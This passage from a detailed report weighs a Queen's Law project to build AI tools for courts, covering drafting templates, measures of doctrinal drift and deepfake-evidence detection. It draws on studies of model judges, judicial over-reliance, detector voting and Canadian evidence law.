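| Correct the language or format of a finished draft | Allowed, and probably not high-risk | Allowed with care | Probably allowed |
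| Summarise the parties' filings | Allowed under the judge's control; unclear whether high-risk | Allowed with care | Probably allowed, if the judge still reads the filings |
| Find statutes and precedents | The court wants this; high-risk unless an exemption applies | Unclear; tests found research unreliable | Unclear; depends on its role in the decision |
| Draft reasons that include legal analysis | Needs further work; probably high-risk | Not recommended at present | Probably needs public consultation first |
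| Recommend an outcome | The Cour de cassation sees no need; high-risk | Not recommended at present; delegation barred | Needs public consultation first |

Even AI summaries can affect the outcome of a case. If a summary leaves out a tenant's main argument, the judge may never consider it, even though the AI hasn't recommended a result. The distinction between preparing and deciding a case is therefore less clear in practice than in most of the rules.

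Research by Suttle and Lillis illustrates a related danger. They took the facts and legal issues from appeal cases in which real judges had disagreed, then had four language models of varying quality write arguments for each side. Other models acted as judges. They assigned the advocates at random over 24,000 trials, which let them separate the effect of an advocate's skill from the merits of the case.

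All 20 models or set-ups favoured some advocates over others. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and more than 90 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. The tests included open-weight models of the kind a court could run itself.

Good arguments should have some influence, especially in cases close enough to divide real judges. Suttle also points out that nobody knows whether human judges are harder to sway. But the result is worrying for a tool meant to help courts with self-represented litigants, who often face a lawyer. A draft that adopted the better-written account could disadvantage the other party before the judge began editing. The project could test for this by giving the tool the same case with a polished and a clumsy version of each side's argument.

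For a first pilot, the team would do better with a narrow task than with complete drafts for judges. One use the Cour de cassation's group examined was help with the orders that record the withdrawal of an appeal. These orders are routine, and staff can easily check a draft against the file. A mistake would still matter, but the tool would not have to assess evidence or decide a disputed point of law.

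### What co-design would require of judges

For the project to be "truly co-designed with courts", as Dahan puts it, judges would have to help choose the tasks, write the legal steps, test them on past cases and decide which errors are unacceptable. They would also need the power to reject a tool even if the researchers wanted to keep developing it. The Cour de cassation's working group is a useful model. It included judges from every chamber, registry staff and data scientists, and proposed a permanent committee to evaluate each tool throughout its life, up to any decision to abandon it.

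Writing flows would take a lot of expert time. A judge has to consider exceptions as well as the usual case, and review the flow when the law changes. Clerks should take part too, because they often know which forms arrive incomplete and which dates are unreliable. Since the grant cannot pay for this work abroad, the partner courts would have to release judges and clerks from their ordinary duties.

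Co-design also raises a problem of judicial independence. If a senior judge writes the steps for a disputed legal question, lower-court judges may feel pressure to follow them even when no binding precedent requires it. The senior judge may also later have to rule on the same question and seem to have prejudged it. Flows should therefore start with settled law, name their authors, and let judges depart from any step without permission.

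Queen's Law does not report that either court has promised case files, staff time or a pilot, and as of early December 2026 neither court appears to have published a description of its role. A trial of AI-drafted reasons on live cases would be hard to justify under Hong Kong's current guidelines. A test on closed cases, however, would fit well with the research that Hong Kong's Judicial Institute already does.

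## Drafting help for judges and consistency between decisions

Dahan's team wants its drafting tools to make decisions more consistent and quicker to write. According to Queen's Law, building the legal reasoning into the templates will ensure "the precision and neutrality required in judicial writing". In experiments, however, built-in legal steps have made AI drafts more complete but not reliably more correct. A separate set of tools will compare finished decisions to find doctrinal drift. This is difficult because two judges can treat every kind of claim identically and still have very different records.

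### What a template would contain

Some courts already use AI to draft decisions. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, describe Shenzhen, China, where judges have a model draft decisions from the case file. Israel is introducing a similar tool built on Google's Gemini. In Germany, systems called FRAUKE and OLGA draft decisions in mass litigation over air passengers' claims and damages claims from the diesel emissions scandal. In all these places, the output is only a draft for a judge to check.

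Claims over late flights show why mass litigation suits a template. Nearly every case raises the same questions: which flight it was, how late it arrived, and whether the airline has a valid excuse. A reasoning flow could take the flight and the delay from the file and calculate any compensation in ordinary code. The excuse is harder, because someone has to weigh the evidence and decide whether a particular strike or storm, for example, excuses the delay. The template could state the legal test and leave a space for the judge's answer, or a model could write the answer, which is much riskier. Queen's Law doesn't specify which the team intends.

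*Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) sets out what an AI system would need to do to judge cases. The paper follows the IRAC order (issue, rule, application, conclusion) and treats finding and applying the rule as the hardest steps. The system must use the version of the statute that was in force at the time of the events and separate the binding part of a precedent from passing remarks, which courts do not label. It must also interpret open terms such as "reasonable" and determine which party loses when the evidence is insufficient. Linna and Linna conclude that AI is currently most useful as an assistant in simple, repetitive cases and as a "sparring partner" for experts in complex ones. Their conclusion comes from analysis, not an experiment, but it is consistent with the project's expectation that high-volume courts will benefit most.

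### Models apply rules more rigidly than judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. Students had reacted in much the same way, but the judges had responded to sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to act more like a judge, but none worked.

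GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is now an old model. The experiment also used only one case, with about eight of the 31 judges assigned to each of its four versions, so it is weak evidence about judges in general.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They ran six experiments with short fictional cases, covering about 50,000 decisions, and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The human participants balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in the circumstances. The models largely considered only the one they were told to follow, whether law or justice. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, but were still far more rigid than people.

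They found that requiring reasons changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. This raises doubts about building reasoning into a template, since a model may fill in an expert's headings without the headings affecting its conclusion.

A missed deadline shows what this rigidity could mean. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (Koref, Held and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who has 15 days to appeal but files on day 16 after being in hospital. A formalistic judge would dismiss the appeal because the statute contains no exception, while another judge would accept it, citing the purpose of the rule and the right of access to a court. Models like those in Katz and Zamir's experiments would probably draft a dismissal. A reasoning flow could include a step on exceptional circumstances, but the model might still give it little weight.

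People disagree about whether the judges' response to sympathy is a fault. A Washington Post commentary, which appears in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that it could reflect either fallibility or superior wisdom. Posner argued in an April 2026 lecture that models are unlikely to replace human judges in the near future, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

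The models' answers in Katz and Zamir's study also varied far less than people's, which would suit a project about consistency. But Suttle describes research by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which the same models, given the same facts and law, often reached different conclusions. That research used hard legal questions, so a model's consistency probably depends on how close the case is. If so, the tool would be least dependable in the cases that most divide judges.

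### Does legal doctrine keep a model in check?

Engel and colleagues tested whether an AI clerk does better when it has to reason in terms of established legal doctrine. They were concerned that models could be politically biased or open to manipulation by the parties. The same concern applies to human judges, and having to justify their decisions in accepted legal terms helps restrain them.

The experiment used 13 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a country has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. All concerned freedom of assembly. Seven models read the Court's own summary of the facts and predicted whether it had found a violation, with reasons. The researchers varied the legal help that each model received:

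| What the models received | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|
| The facts only | 73% |
| The facts and an explanation of the legal test | 75% |
| The facts and relevant passages from the Court's guide to its case law | 80% |
| The facts and material from a structured map of the legal concepts | 87% |
| Passages and map, side by side | 90% |
| Passages and map, combined into an outline for the particular case | 96% |

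Of these, explaining the legal test comes closest to simply requiring the model to reason in doctrine, but its gain of two points could easily be chance, and it did not improve the quality of the reasoning. Engel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that legislators could usefully require AI drafts to use the categories of legal doctrine. Their results better support giving the model the right legal materials in a well-organised form.

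The outline resembles a reasoning flow. It listed the questions to answer, the precedents to consider and the points likely to be decisive, but left every legal conclusion to the model. However, GPT-5 wrote a new outline for each case, whereas a judge would write one reasoning flow for many cases. The result doesn't show that a general template would work as well, or that a small model could do the task without a larger one writing the outline.

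With 13 cases, a single case moves a model's score by almost eight points. Extra material also sometimes lowered accuracy. GPT-5, at its higher reasoning setting, fell from 85 to 54 per cent when it received the passages from the guide. The researchers chose cases that two of the models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, could not have seen in training, and both models improved with the outline. But GPT-5's more recent training data and the 2025 edition of the guide could each have contained information about the test cases.

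The experiment measured the models' agreement with the Court and gave them a neutral summary of the facts instead of the parties' arguments, so it did not directly test bias or manipulation. Suttle and Lillis's study is more relevant to manipulation because its models judged cases argued by stronger and weaker AI advocates. In a typical pairing, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time, regardless of which side it represented. Repeating that study with and without a legal outline would show whether doctrine makes a model harder to sway.

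*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested expert-written steps more directly, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the same court's freedom of expression cases. The legal test in these cases has four steps: whether the state interfered with the person's expression, whether the law allowed it, whether the aim was legitimate, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. GPT-5.4 worked without instructions on these steps, with a legal expert's description of them, or with a description it had derived from the Court's guide. Three senior law students then compared its reasoning with the Court's in 22 cases.

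The expert's steps raised the average completeness score from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5 and shortened the answers by more than a quarter. But GPT-5.4 predicted the outcome correctly in 77 per cent of cases with the steps and 82 per cent without them, a difference of one case. A program that always answered "violation" would also have scored 77 per cent. Completeness and correctness were almost unrelated, so a judge could not have told from the thoroughness of an analysis whether its conclusion was right.

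In a Turkish case about printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners, the Court found no violation, partly because it would have been unreasonable to make prison staff check large numbers of such pages. GPT-5.4 went through the required steps but did not take this practical burden into account. It also suggested, without firmly concluding, that the restriction had been unlawful, and gave weight to a lower court's ruling that Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned. The comparison on lawfulness was a little unfair, because the parties had not disputed that point and the model had not seen their submissions.

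Raina and colleagues also had three other models grade the answers. The models' grades agreed with one another more than the students' did, but only weakly with the students' average. Some of that mismatch may arise because the students' exact scores varied too. It is still a reason for caution about Engel and colleagues' quality scores, which, unlike their outcome figures, depend mainly on grading by models. Judges should mark at least some of the answers in the court project's own benchmarks.

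### Following a case from claim to judgment

A draft judgment depends on a series of earlier choices, while most tests examine only one of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JurisBench*, built a benchmark that follows a Chinese civil case through the whole process. Its main part contains 1,000 disputes over traffic accidents, divided into simple, intermediate and complex cases. The model works through four stages:

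- It reads the plaintiff's argument and identifies the type of claim.
- It reads the defendant's reply and identifies the points in dispute.
- It picks out the relevant facts from those the court found, names the laws and articles that apply, and writes the reasons.
- It calculates each item of compensation, writes the result and names the court that would hear an appeal.

The researchers first gave the models the correct answers to all earlier stages, so that each score reflected a single task. They then made two of the strongest models continue from their own answers, and a score of zero at any point ended the case.

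On simple cases with correct inputs, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.98 for the type of claim and 0.92 for the written reasons, but only 0.54 for the exact articles. That was still the best article score among ten models, and Llama 3.3 scored 0.05. A draft can closely resemble the court's reasons and still cite the wrong provisions. The models apparently cited articles without looking them up, so searching an official database should help.

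Chen and colleagues multiply the nine scores to estimate how often a model would get everything right, which gives 7.9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. This is a poor estimate of how many drafts a judge could use. Several scores measure similarity to the court's text, so a score of 0.92 does not mean that 92 per cent of the reasons were acceptable. Some errors, such as naming the wrong appeal court, would also be easy to correct.

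The unassisted runs are more useful to someone designing a tool. About half of Gemini 3 Pro's first failures were in identifying the issues in dispute. The open-weight Qwen3 most often failed first at picking out the relevant facts. If a judge confirmed the issues and facts before the tool began writing, the later stages would start from sound inputs. A reasoning flow can stop at those steps and wait for the judge, while an ordinary chatbot given the whole file would usually go straight to a finished draft.

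### Will judges check the draft?

A judge who receives a polished draft has less reason to work the case out independently. Checking the draft for mistakes takes less effort than reaching a decision from the file, and a wrong assumption early in the draft can make the rest look sensible. Engel and colleagues expect judges with heavy caseloads to be tempted to trust the model, and overloaded courts are the ones the project most wants to help.

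Some unchecked drafts have already become court documents. Lawfare reports that two American federal judges acknowledged that people in their chambers had used AI to draft orders containing hallucinations. One of the judges had attributed invented quotations to the defendants and indicated that motions to dismiss had failed when they had succeeded. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes a Quebec judgment that cited fake cases, which the newspaper La Presse reported in March. Quebec's courts have since told judges not to use AI to draft their reasons. These incidents show that errors can get past a judge, but not how often, because nobody can count the errors that went unnoticed.

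More judges could now make this mistake. In a survey of 112 American federal judges, nearly one in four used AI tools daily or weekly, according to the ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows*.

The closest thing to an experiment on over-reliance among working judges took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology. The third received only the general course.

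Courts with more judges who had both the tool and the specific training resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent of the average. Appeals fell slightly, and ratings of the judges' writing rose slightly. Appeals would probably have gone up if many judges had been signing bad drafts.

But appeals don't reveal every mistake, because a losing party has to notice the error and be able to pay for an appeal, which is hardest for people without lawyers. The writing ratings came partly from a language model, which might give a high score to a fluent decision that is wrong. None of the study's main outcomes directly measures whether judges caught the assistant's errors.

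Judges who received the specific training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those who took the general course. They also used it more for improving and summarising text, and less for open legal questions and for generating complete texts. The gain in resolved cases came with training that steered judges away from the riskiest uses, so it is good evidence for help with editing but much weaker evidence for templates that supply the legal analysis.

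Dahan's team could test over-reliance by giving judges closed files with draft decisions, planting a serious mistake in some of the drafts, and having a comparison group decide the same files without drafts. Whether the tool reduces mistakes would depend on how often its drafts are wrong and how carefully judges read them. Judges working alone might, for example, make a serious mistake in 8 per cent of cases. If 5 per cent of drafts contain such a mistake and judges catch 60 per cent of those, mistakes from the drafts will remain in 2 per cent of decisions, which is well below 8 per cent, so the tool could help. If 20 per cent of drafts are wrong and judges catch 40 per cent of the mistakes, they will remain in 12 per cent of decisions, and the court would be better off without the tool.

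The same trial could test a safeguard by having half the judges write down a provisional conclusion before they see the draft. If those judges catch more errors than the others, the extra time may be worthwhile.

### How to measure doctrinal drift

The faculty's account gives no method for measuring drift. The easiest approach is to compare how often judges grant the same kind of claim, which can be badly misleading. In this invented example, Judge A grants 60 of 100 claims and Judge B grants 45:

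| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong claims heard | 80 | 50 |
| Strong claims granted | 56 (70%) | 35 (70%) |
| Weak claims heard | 20 | 50 |
| Weak claims granted | 4 (20%) | 10 (20%) |
| All claims granted | 60 | 45 |

The judges treat both kinds of claim identically. Judge A heard 30 more strong claims and 30 fewer weak ones, and a strong claim is 50 percentage points more likely to succeed, which accounts for the entire gap of 15 grants (30 × 0.5). Applying each judge's rates to the combined caseload of 130 strong and 70 weak claims confirms this, since both judges would then grant 105 of the 200, or 52.5 per cent.

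Equal totals can also hide a real difference. If Judge C heard the same mix of claims as Judge B, and granted 90 per cent of the strong ones and 30 per cent of the weak ones, Judge C would grant 60 in all. Judge A's total is the same, although Judge C is more generous with both kinds of claim.

Sorting the claims is difficult, though the arithmetic afterwards is simple. If the tool rates a claim's strength from the written decision, the rating will partly reflect the judge's own opinion, since judges who reject a claim usually describe it as weak. People who don't know the outcome could rate the claims from the original filings instead, but that takes time and access to the files.

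Random assignment gives judges a similar mix of cases over the long run, but their results can still differ by chance. If two judges applied identical standards to 100 randomly assigned claims each, and granted about half of them, their totals would differ by 14 or more in roughly one comparison out of 20. A court with 100 judges has 4,950 possible pairs, so around 250 pairs would show a gap of that size even if every judge applied the same standards. A tool that flagged every such pair would cast suspicion on many judges without good reason.

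Changes over time are even harder to interpret. A court may grant fewer claims because it is properly following a higher court that has narrowed the rule. Or defendants may start settling the strong claims once the law becomes clear, which leaves the court with weaker ones. To distinguish these explanations from drift, the tool would have to examine the judges' reasons as well as the results.

Koref and colleagues show how researchers can do this. They studied the two highest Czech courts below the Constitutional Court, the Supreme Court, which handles civil and criminal cases, and the Supreme Administrative Court. Legal scholars had often called the Supreme Court formalistic and the Supreme Administrative Court more open in its reasoning, but they had little systematic evidence. The team collected 272 decisions and had law students mark eight types of argument in 9,183 paragraphs. The types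 included the wording of a statute, earlier cases, the purpose of a rule, and practical consequences. The students also labelled each whole decision as formalistic or not.

The two courts used a similar mix of arguments. Across both, 37.4 per cent of arguments relied on earlier cases and only 5.7 per cent on the wording of a statute, which does not fit the stereotype of courts tied to the text. Yet the annotators labelled 64 per cent of the Supreme Court's decisions as formalistic, compared with 50 per cent of the Supreme Administrative Court's. Counting arguments would have missed most of that difference because, as Koref and colleagues explain, one decisive appeal to a legal principle can outweigh many minor references to a statute.

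Some categories were also very hard to apply. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.8, agreement between annotators was about 0.95 for arguments from earlier cases but only 0.2 for practical consequences. The annotation took more than 1,000 hours, and repeated changes to the instructions helped only modestly. Koref and colleagues think the problem lies in the legal concepts themselves. A drift detector could therefore track fairly reliably which precedents judges cite, but a finding that one judge cares more about practical consequences would mean little.

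Their software is encouraging for a court that wants to run such a tool on its own computers. It combined small open models with an older type of classifier and scored 0.84 on a balanced version of F1 when labelling whole decisions as formalistic or not. The test set had only 29 decisions, so the score is a rough estimate.

The project's drafting tools could make inconsistency between decisions harder to find. If every judge starts from the same template, the written reasons will look alike even when the judges weigh similar evidence differently. A comparison tool that relied on those reasons would then overstate how consistent the decisions are, so the team would also need to examine outcomes and the original filings.

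### Should decisions be more alike?

People with the same claim should not win or lose depending on which judge is free that day. Inconsistency is especially hard on litigants without lawyers, who are less likely to know how a particular judge usually rules. Standard reasons could also help the losing party see which point decided the case. For courts with thousands of similar claims, these are strong arguments for templates.

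Critics object that the law sometimes deliberately leaves room for different answers. A word such as "reasonable" lets judges respond to facts that the legislature did not foresee. *The Use of AI in Canadian Courts* argues that judges also must weigh human, emotional considerations and the wider policy effects of their rulings. A template that lists the usual factors may encourage a judge to consider only those. If a model filled in the answers, the rigidity that Katz and Zamir found would add to the problem.

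Templates could also slow changes in how courts interpret the law. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, treats the Convention as a living instrument whose meaning can develop over time. Courts often develop the law by disagreeing until a higher court settles the question. A template based on past decisions repeats the current interpretation, so if all the lower courts use it, the higher court may see fewer alternatives.

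A third concern is judicial independence. Lee points out that Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees anyone charged with an offence a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. Judges must therefore be free from the influence of the government, the parties and anyone else, and Lee finds this hard to reconcile with a system whose reasoning even its designers cannot see. A judge who appears as an outlier in drift statistics may also start to follow colleagues to avoid attention, even if the colleagues are wrong.

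Supporters of templates can answer that judges without AI are also open to influence. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment responded to sympathy for the defendant, which the researchers had treated as legally irrelevant. A template can leave room for discretion and include a place for judges to explain briefly why they departed from the usual answer. A higher court could find these explanations more easily than a new argument in the middle of a long judgment, so a well-designed template might help the law to change.

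The critics' best reply is that departing from a template takes more time than accepting it, so in an overloaded court the standard answer could prevail without anyone having decided that it should. A shared mistake would also be harder to discover, because judges using the same faulty template would not reach conflicting decisions. When judges reason independently and one misreads a rule, such conflicts give the parties a reason to appeal.

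This reply is persuasive only for open questions. On settled ones, such as how to calculate a deadline, nobody benefits when judges differ. The templates should supply the current rule, the calculation and the layout, and leave the judge to write the answer wherever the law calls for judgment. That would save less time than generating a complete draft, but it would avoid using the model for the part where it has performed worst.

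The comparison tools would likewise do less harm if they reported results by legal issue instead of by judge. A court that found its judges reading "reasonable notice" in three different ways could discuss the differences openly or wait for an appeal to settle the question. Ranking judges would mainly pressure the outliers to conform.

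## Detecting fabricated evidence

The project's other main area is helping judges decide whether a photograph, video or recording is genuine. This comes earlier in a case than the drafting tools, which would work from facts that a court has already found. Dahan's plan to combine visual, audio and metadata signals is sensible, because a forger who produces a perfect face may still get the voice or the file's creation date wrong. But ordinary handling of a file weakens all three signals, and a better-funded Canadian team is building a detector that has not yet produced a useful answer outside the laboratory.

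### What the picture, sound and metadata can reveal

Some fakes contain mistakes that a person can notice. In 2025 a California trial court dismissed *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* because it suspected that AI had created or altered some of the plaintiffs' evidence. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that the people in the videos had little expression in their voices and faces, which helped raise the court's suspicion. Emily Hazlett, a Canadian litigator interviewed for the article, worries about what will happen when the technology no longer leaves such signs.

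Software can look for traces too faint to see. A camera's sensor adds a slight pattern of noise to every picture it takes, and an inserted face may not have that pattern. Image generators can also leave regular patterns in the fine detail. Compression is a serious problem for both checks because it shrinks files by discarding detail that viewers would not miss. A screenshot or a resized copy loses even more. On a poor copy, it works better to check whether the shadows and reflections fit a single scene, but newer generators get these wrong less often.

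Synthetic speech may have odd breathing or rhythm, and a sentence inserted into a recording may lack the room's echo or background hum. Video allows a further check, since a speaker's lips have to close to make the sounds of p, b and m. Genuine recordings can fail these tests too, because phone calls lose some frequencies, noise-reduction software removes the sound of the room, and a bad connection can put the picture and sound out of sync.

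Metadata can record when and on what device someone made a file, and which program last saved it. It is most useful when it conflicts with a party's account, for example if a photograph supposedly taken during a flood in March has a creation date in May. However, free software can change metadata. Many apps also remove it when people share a file, so missing metadata is only weak evidence of fraud.

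A messaging app may compress a file's picture and sound and remove its metadata in one step. All three signals, which would have been useful on the original file, can therefore fail on the copy that reaches the court.

Detectors can also fail on fakes from newer generators. A detector usually learns from examples of real and fake material, so it is best at recognising fakes from generators like those in its training examples. *Deepfakes in Court*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, calls the contest between forgers and detectors a game of cat and mouse. Open-source detectors are particularly vulnerable because a forger can run one privately and adjust a fake until it passes.

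Some AI companies add an invisible watermark to the images their models produce. If the watermark survives, it is a much clearer signal than faint traces in the pixels, but people can still misinterpret it. In November 2026 Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress, posted a photograph of himself watching a football game. According to *Don't Be Like Ro Khanna* (Novak, 2026), users of X ran it through tools from Google and OpenAI, which flagged it, and a note on the post called the image AI-generated. The photograph was real, but Khanna said he had used AI to blur some family photos for privacy. The tools had apparently detected this editing, and the users took it as proof that AI had made the whole picture. A court could make the same mistake with a tenant's photograph of a flooded kitchen if the tenant had used AI to blur a child's face.

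### The CIFAR detector

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, funds a two-year project on the same problem with a reported budget of $700,000. That is more than Dahan's NSERC award, which covers five years and also funds drafting tools. Maura Grossman, a computer science professor at the University of Waterloo who also teaches at Osgoode Hall Law School, co-directs the project. The University of Ottawa's *Safeguarding courts from synthetic contents* describes the planned tool as free, open-source and suitable for court officers and self-represented litigants, since expert analysis is often too costly or unavailable.

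The team has built a system in which several state-of-the-art algorithms vote on whether AI generated an item. In CityNews Toronto's *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (30 October 2026), Grossman says it is proving difficult to make a tool that works as well in the real world as it seems to in the lab. She had tried the system in two real-life situations, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be helpful. The article doesn't describe the two items or give any laboratory figures, and two attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate.

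Grossman's explanation is mostly about how files change or get lost. An image on social media has been compressed and has probably lost its metadata. If somebody sues over it three years later, the original has probably disappeared. An emailed file also changes as people pass it on. These are normal conditions for evidence, so a detector that needs a clean original will often not have one.

With about a year left, the team plans to consult law enforcement and policymakers. Grossman is still hopeful, but says the team has become "more modest" about the idea that one tool could solve the problem. She now expects law, regulation and public education to help, and suggests that lawmakers may need to ban creating some kinds of content. Because the CIFAR tool is meant to be open source, Dahan's team could test it on court files before building another detector.

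### Why extra votes may add little

Voting works well when the detectors make different mistakes. Suppose five hypothetical detectors are each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will then be right about 94 per cent of the time, because three or more detectors will seldom be wrong about the same file. If all five always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80 per cent of the time, the same as one detector alone.

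Shared weaknesses can make the vote less accurate than a single detector. If each of the five detectors catches only 20 per cent of a new generator's fakes, the majority will catch only about 6 per cent, even if the detectors err independently, because those that miss a fake usually outvote any that catch it.

Weaknesses of this kind are probably common. Detectors trained on similar collections of fakes tend to miss the same new fakes, and compression removes traces that many detectors rely on.

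A stricter voting rule, requiring at least four of the five unrelated detectors to agree, would reduce wrong answers from about 6 per cent to less than 1 per cent but leave about a quarter of files without an answer. For a court, no answer is better than a confident wrong one, although it doesn't help the judge decide whether a file is fabricated.

Dahan plans to combine picture, sound and metadata. This has an advantage over adding more image detectors, because the three signals are more likely to fail for different reasons. The advantage largely disappears when the exhibit is a silent, heavily compressed clip with no metadata.

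### How much a flag proves

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the exhibits it flags if few exhibits are fake. In a hypothetical example, a court screens 10,000 exhibits, of which 2 per cent are fake, with a detector that correctly classifies 95 per cent of both fake and genuine exhibits. It flags 190 of the 200 fakes, but also 490 of the 9,800 genuine exhibits, so about 28 per cent of the flagged exhibits (190 of 680) are fake.

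The same detector is much more useful if the court runs it only on exhibits that someone has already given a specific reason to doubt. The second column assumes that 30 per cent of those are fake:

| | Every exhibit | Exhibits with a specific reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibits tested | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Fake exhibits | 200 | 300 |
| Fake exhibits flagged | 190 | 285 |
| Genuine exhibits flagged | 490 | 35 |
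| Share of flagged exhibits that are fake | 28% | 89% |

A judge therefore needs to know why someone tested an exhibit as well as what the detector found. The detector also has to remain accurate on the type of file in question. If compression reduced its accuracy to 70 per cent, only half of the flagged exhibits in the second column would be fake.

Clean results also need careful interpretation. When the court screens every exhibit, only 10 of the 9,320 that pass are fake, mainly because fakes were rare to begin with rather than because the detector is excellent. Those 10 may include the most skilful fakes.

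### What a court needs beyond a score

The US Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal courts' rules, has listed what a judge should examine before admitting AI output. The list covers AI evidence in general, but it also works well as a specification for a deepfake detector.

The committee asks whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. An error rate measured on clean video is a poor guide to the system's accuracy on a voice message that three people have forwarded. The developers should publish separate rates for missed fakes and for genuine files wrongly flagged, broken down by file type and degree of compression. They should also publish how often the system gives no answer.

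A court also needs reasons that a party can challenge. A score of "82 per cent likely to be fake" gives the other side nothing to answer. If the tool reports that the background hum stops between seconds 14 and 19, the party can explain that the phone's noise reduction cut it, or produce another copy. But the stated reason must have affected the score, and that is as hard to establish here as it is for written legal reasoning. According to the committee's draft note, if nobody can explain how an AI process works, the court should in most cases find that its reliability has not been shown. An expert may overcome that problem by describing how the system was trained and presenting studies that show a low error rate.

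The other side then needs a fair chance to test the result. The committee's note mentions giving opponents and independent evaluators access to the system, and keeping records that let someone reproduce the output. An opponent could run the detector on undisputed recordings from the same phone. If it flagged those too, its result would be weak evidence. Open-source code makes this possible, but a litigant without a lawyer may not know how to do it or be able to pay someone who does.

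Dahan's tools are for courts, and a judge who ran a detector privately would be relying on evidence that neither party had seen. The judge should disclose the result, the software version and the file tested, and let both sides respond before ruling. Grossman says someone will still have to testify about why they believe an item is genuine or fake.

The standard of proof also depends on the case. In a criminal trial over making a deepfake, the prosecution has to prove the fabrication beyond reasonable doubt. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap as Canada weighs AI-era legal* (Sandle, 2026) connects the acquittal in that state's first such prosecution with the difficulty of proving that AI made something. An acquittal doesn't reveal the jurors' reasons, but a detector's score alone would rarely meet the criminal standard.

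### Authentication, admissibility and weight in Canada

Authentication means showing a court that a piece of evidence is what the party offering it says it is. Canadian law sets a low threshold. Under the Canada Evidence Act, a party offering an electronic document needs only evidence capable of supporting a finding that the document is what it purports to be. For a photograph, testimony from someone who recognises the scene may be enough. If the evidence is admissible, the judge or jury then decides how much weight to give it, which may be none, so admission does not mean the court has found the item genuine.

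Parliament added provisions on electronic evidence to the Act in 2000, long before people could make convincing fake videos on a phone. According to Mach, the Act presumes that electronic evidence is authentic and accurate if the system that stored it was working properly. Kelly Friedman, a litigator who specialises in electronic evidence, objects that many deepfakes could easily meet that standard. For example, she says a court will admit a photograph if it is technically a photograph, and only then consider how much weight to give it.

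The presumption concerns the integrity of the system that recorded or stored the document. It applies only when there is no evidence to the contrary, and it does not remove the separate requirement to authenticate the document. But Friedman's main point is sound, because a phone that is working properly will store a fake as accurately as a genuine file.

The older case law on video has a similar gap. In *R. v. Nikolovski* (1996), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that a trial judge could identify a robber by comparing a security video with the accused, even if no witness could identify him. The Court's reasoning assumed that someone had first shown that the tape was unaltered. That was usually easy in 1996, when the shop had the cassette and few people could have faked its contents.

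Canadian judges can also exclude evidence whose prejudicial effect outweighs its value. They have rarely had occasion to apply these rules to deepfakes. Mach reports that, as of late October 2026, no Canadian court had published a civil ruling on an attempt to use deepfake evidence. Hazlett warns against taking comfort from this, because successful deepfakes go undetected.

### When someone calls genuine evidence fake

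Hazlett says that most Canadian cases so far have been criminal cases involving the "deepfake defence", in which a party claims that credible evidence is fabricated. American defence lawyers have begun using it too, according to the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*. In Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025), Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher, says the defence could gain acceptance against police body-camera footage where people don't trust the police.

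American judges have generally been unsympathetic to unsupported claims that evidence could be a deepfake. Mitchell describes *Huang v. Tesla*, in which Tesla refused to admit that a video of Elon Musk discussing Autopilot's safety was authentic, arguing that his fame could make him a target for deepfakes. The court objected that any famous person could then hide behind the same argument. The Iowa Supreme Court held that merely suggesting a video could be a deepfake does not keep it out of evidence, in a decision reported in October 2026 by the legal blog internetcases.

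A free detector could make false claims of fabrication harder to dismiss. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine files, a party that tests 20 genuine exhibits from the other side will get one false alarm on average. That party could then show the judge the flagged exhibit and not mention the other 19. Courts should therefore require parties to disclose every test they ran, including those that found nothing suspicious.

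### The proposed American rules

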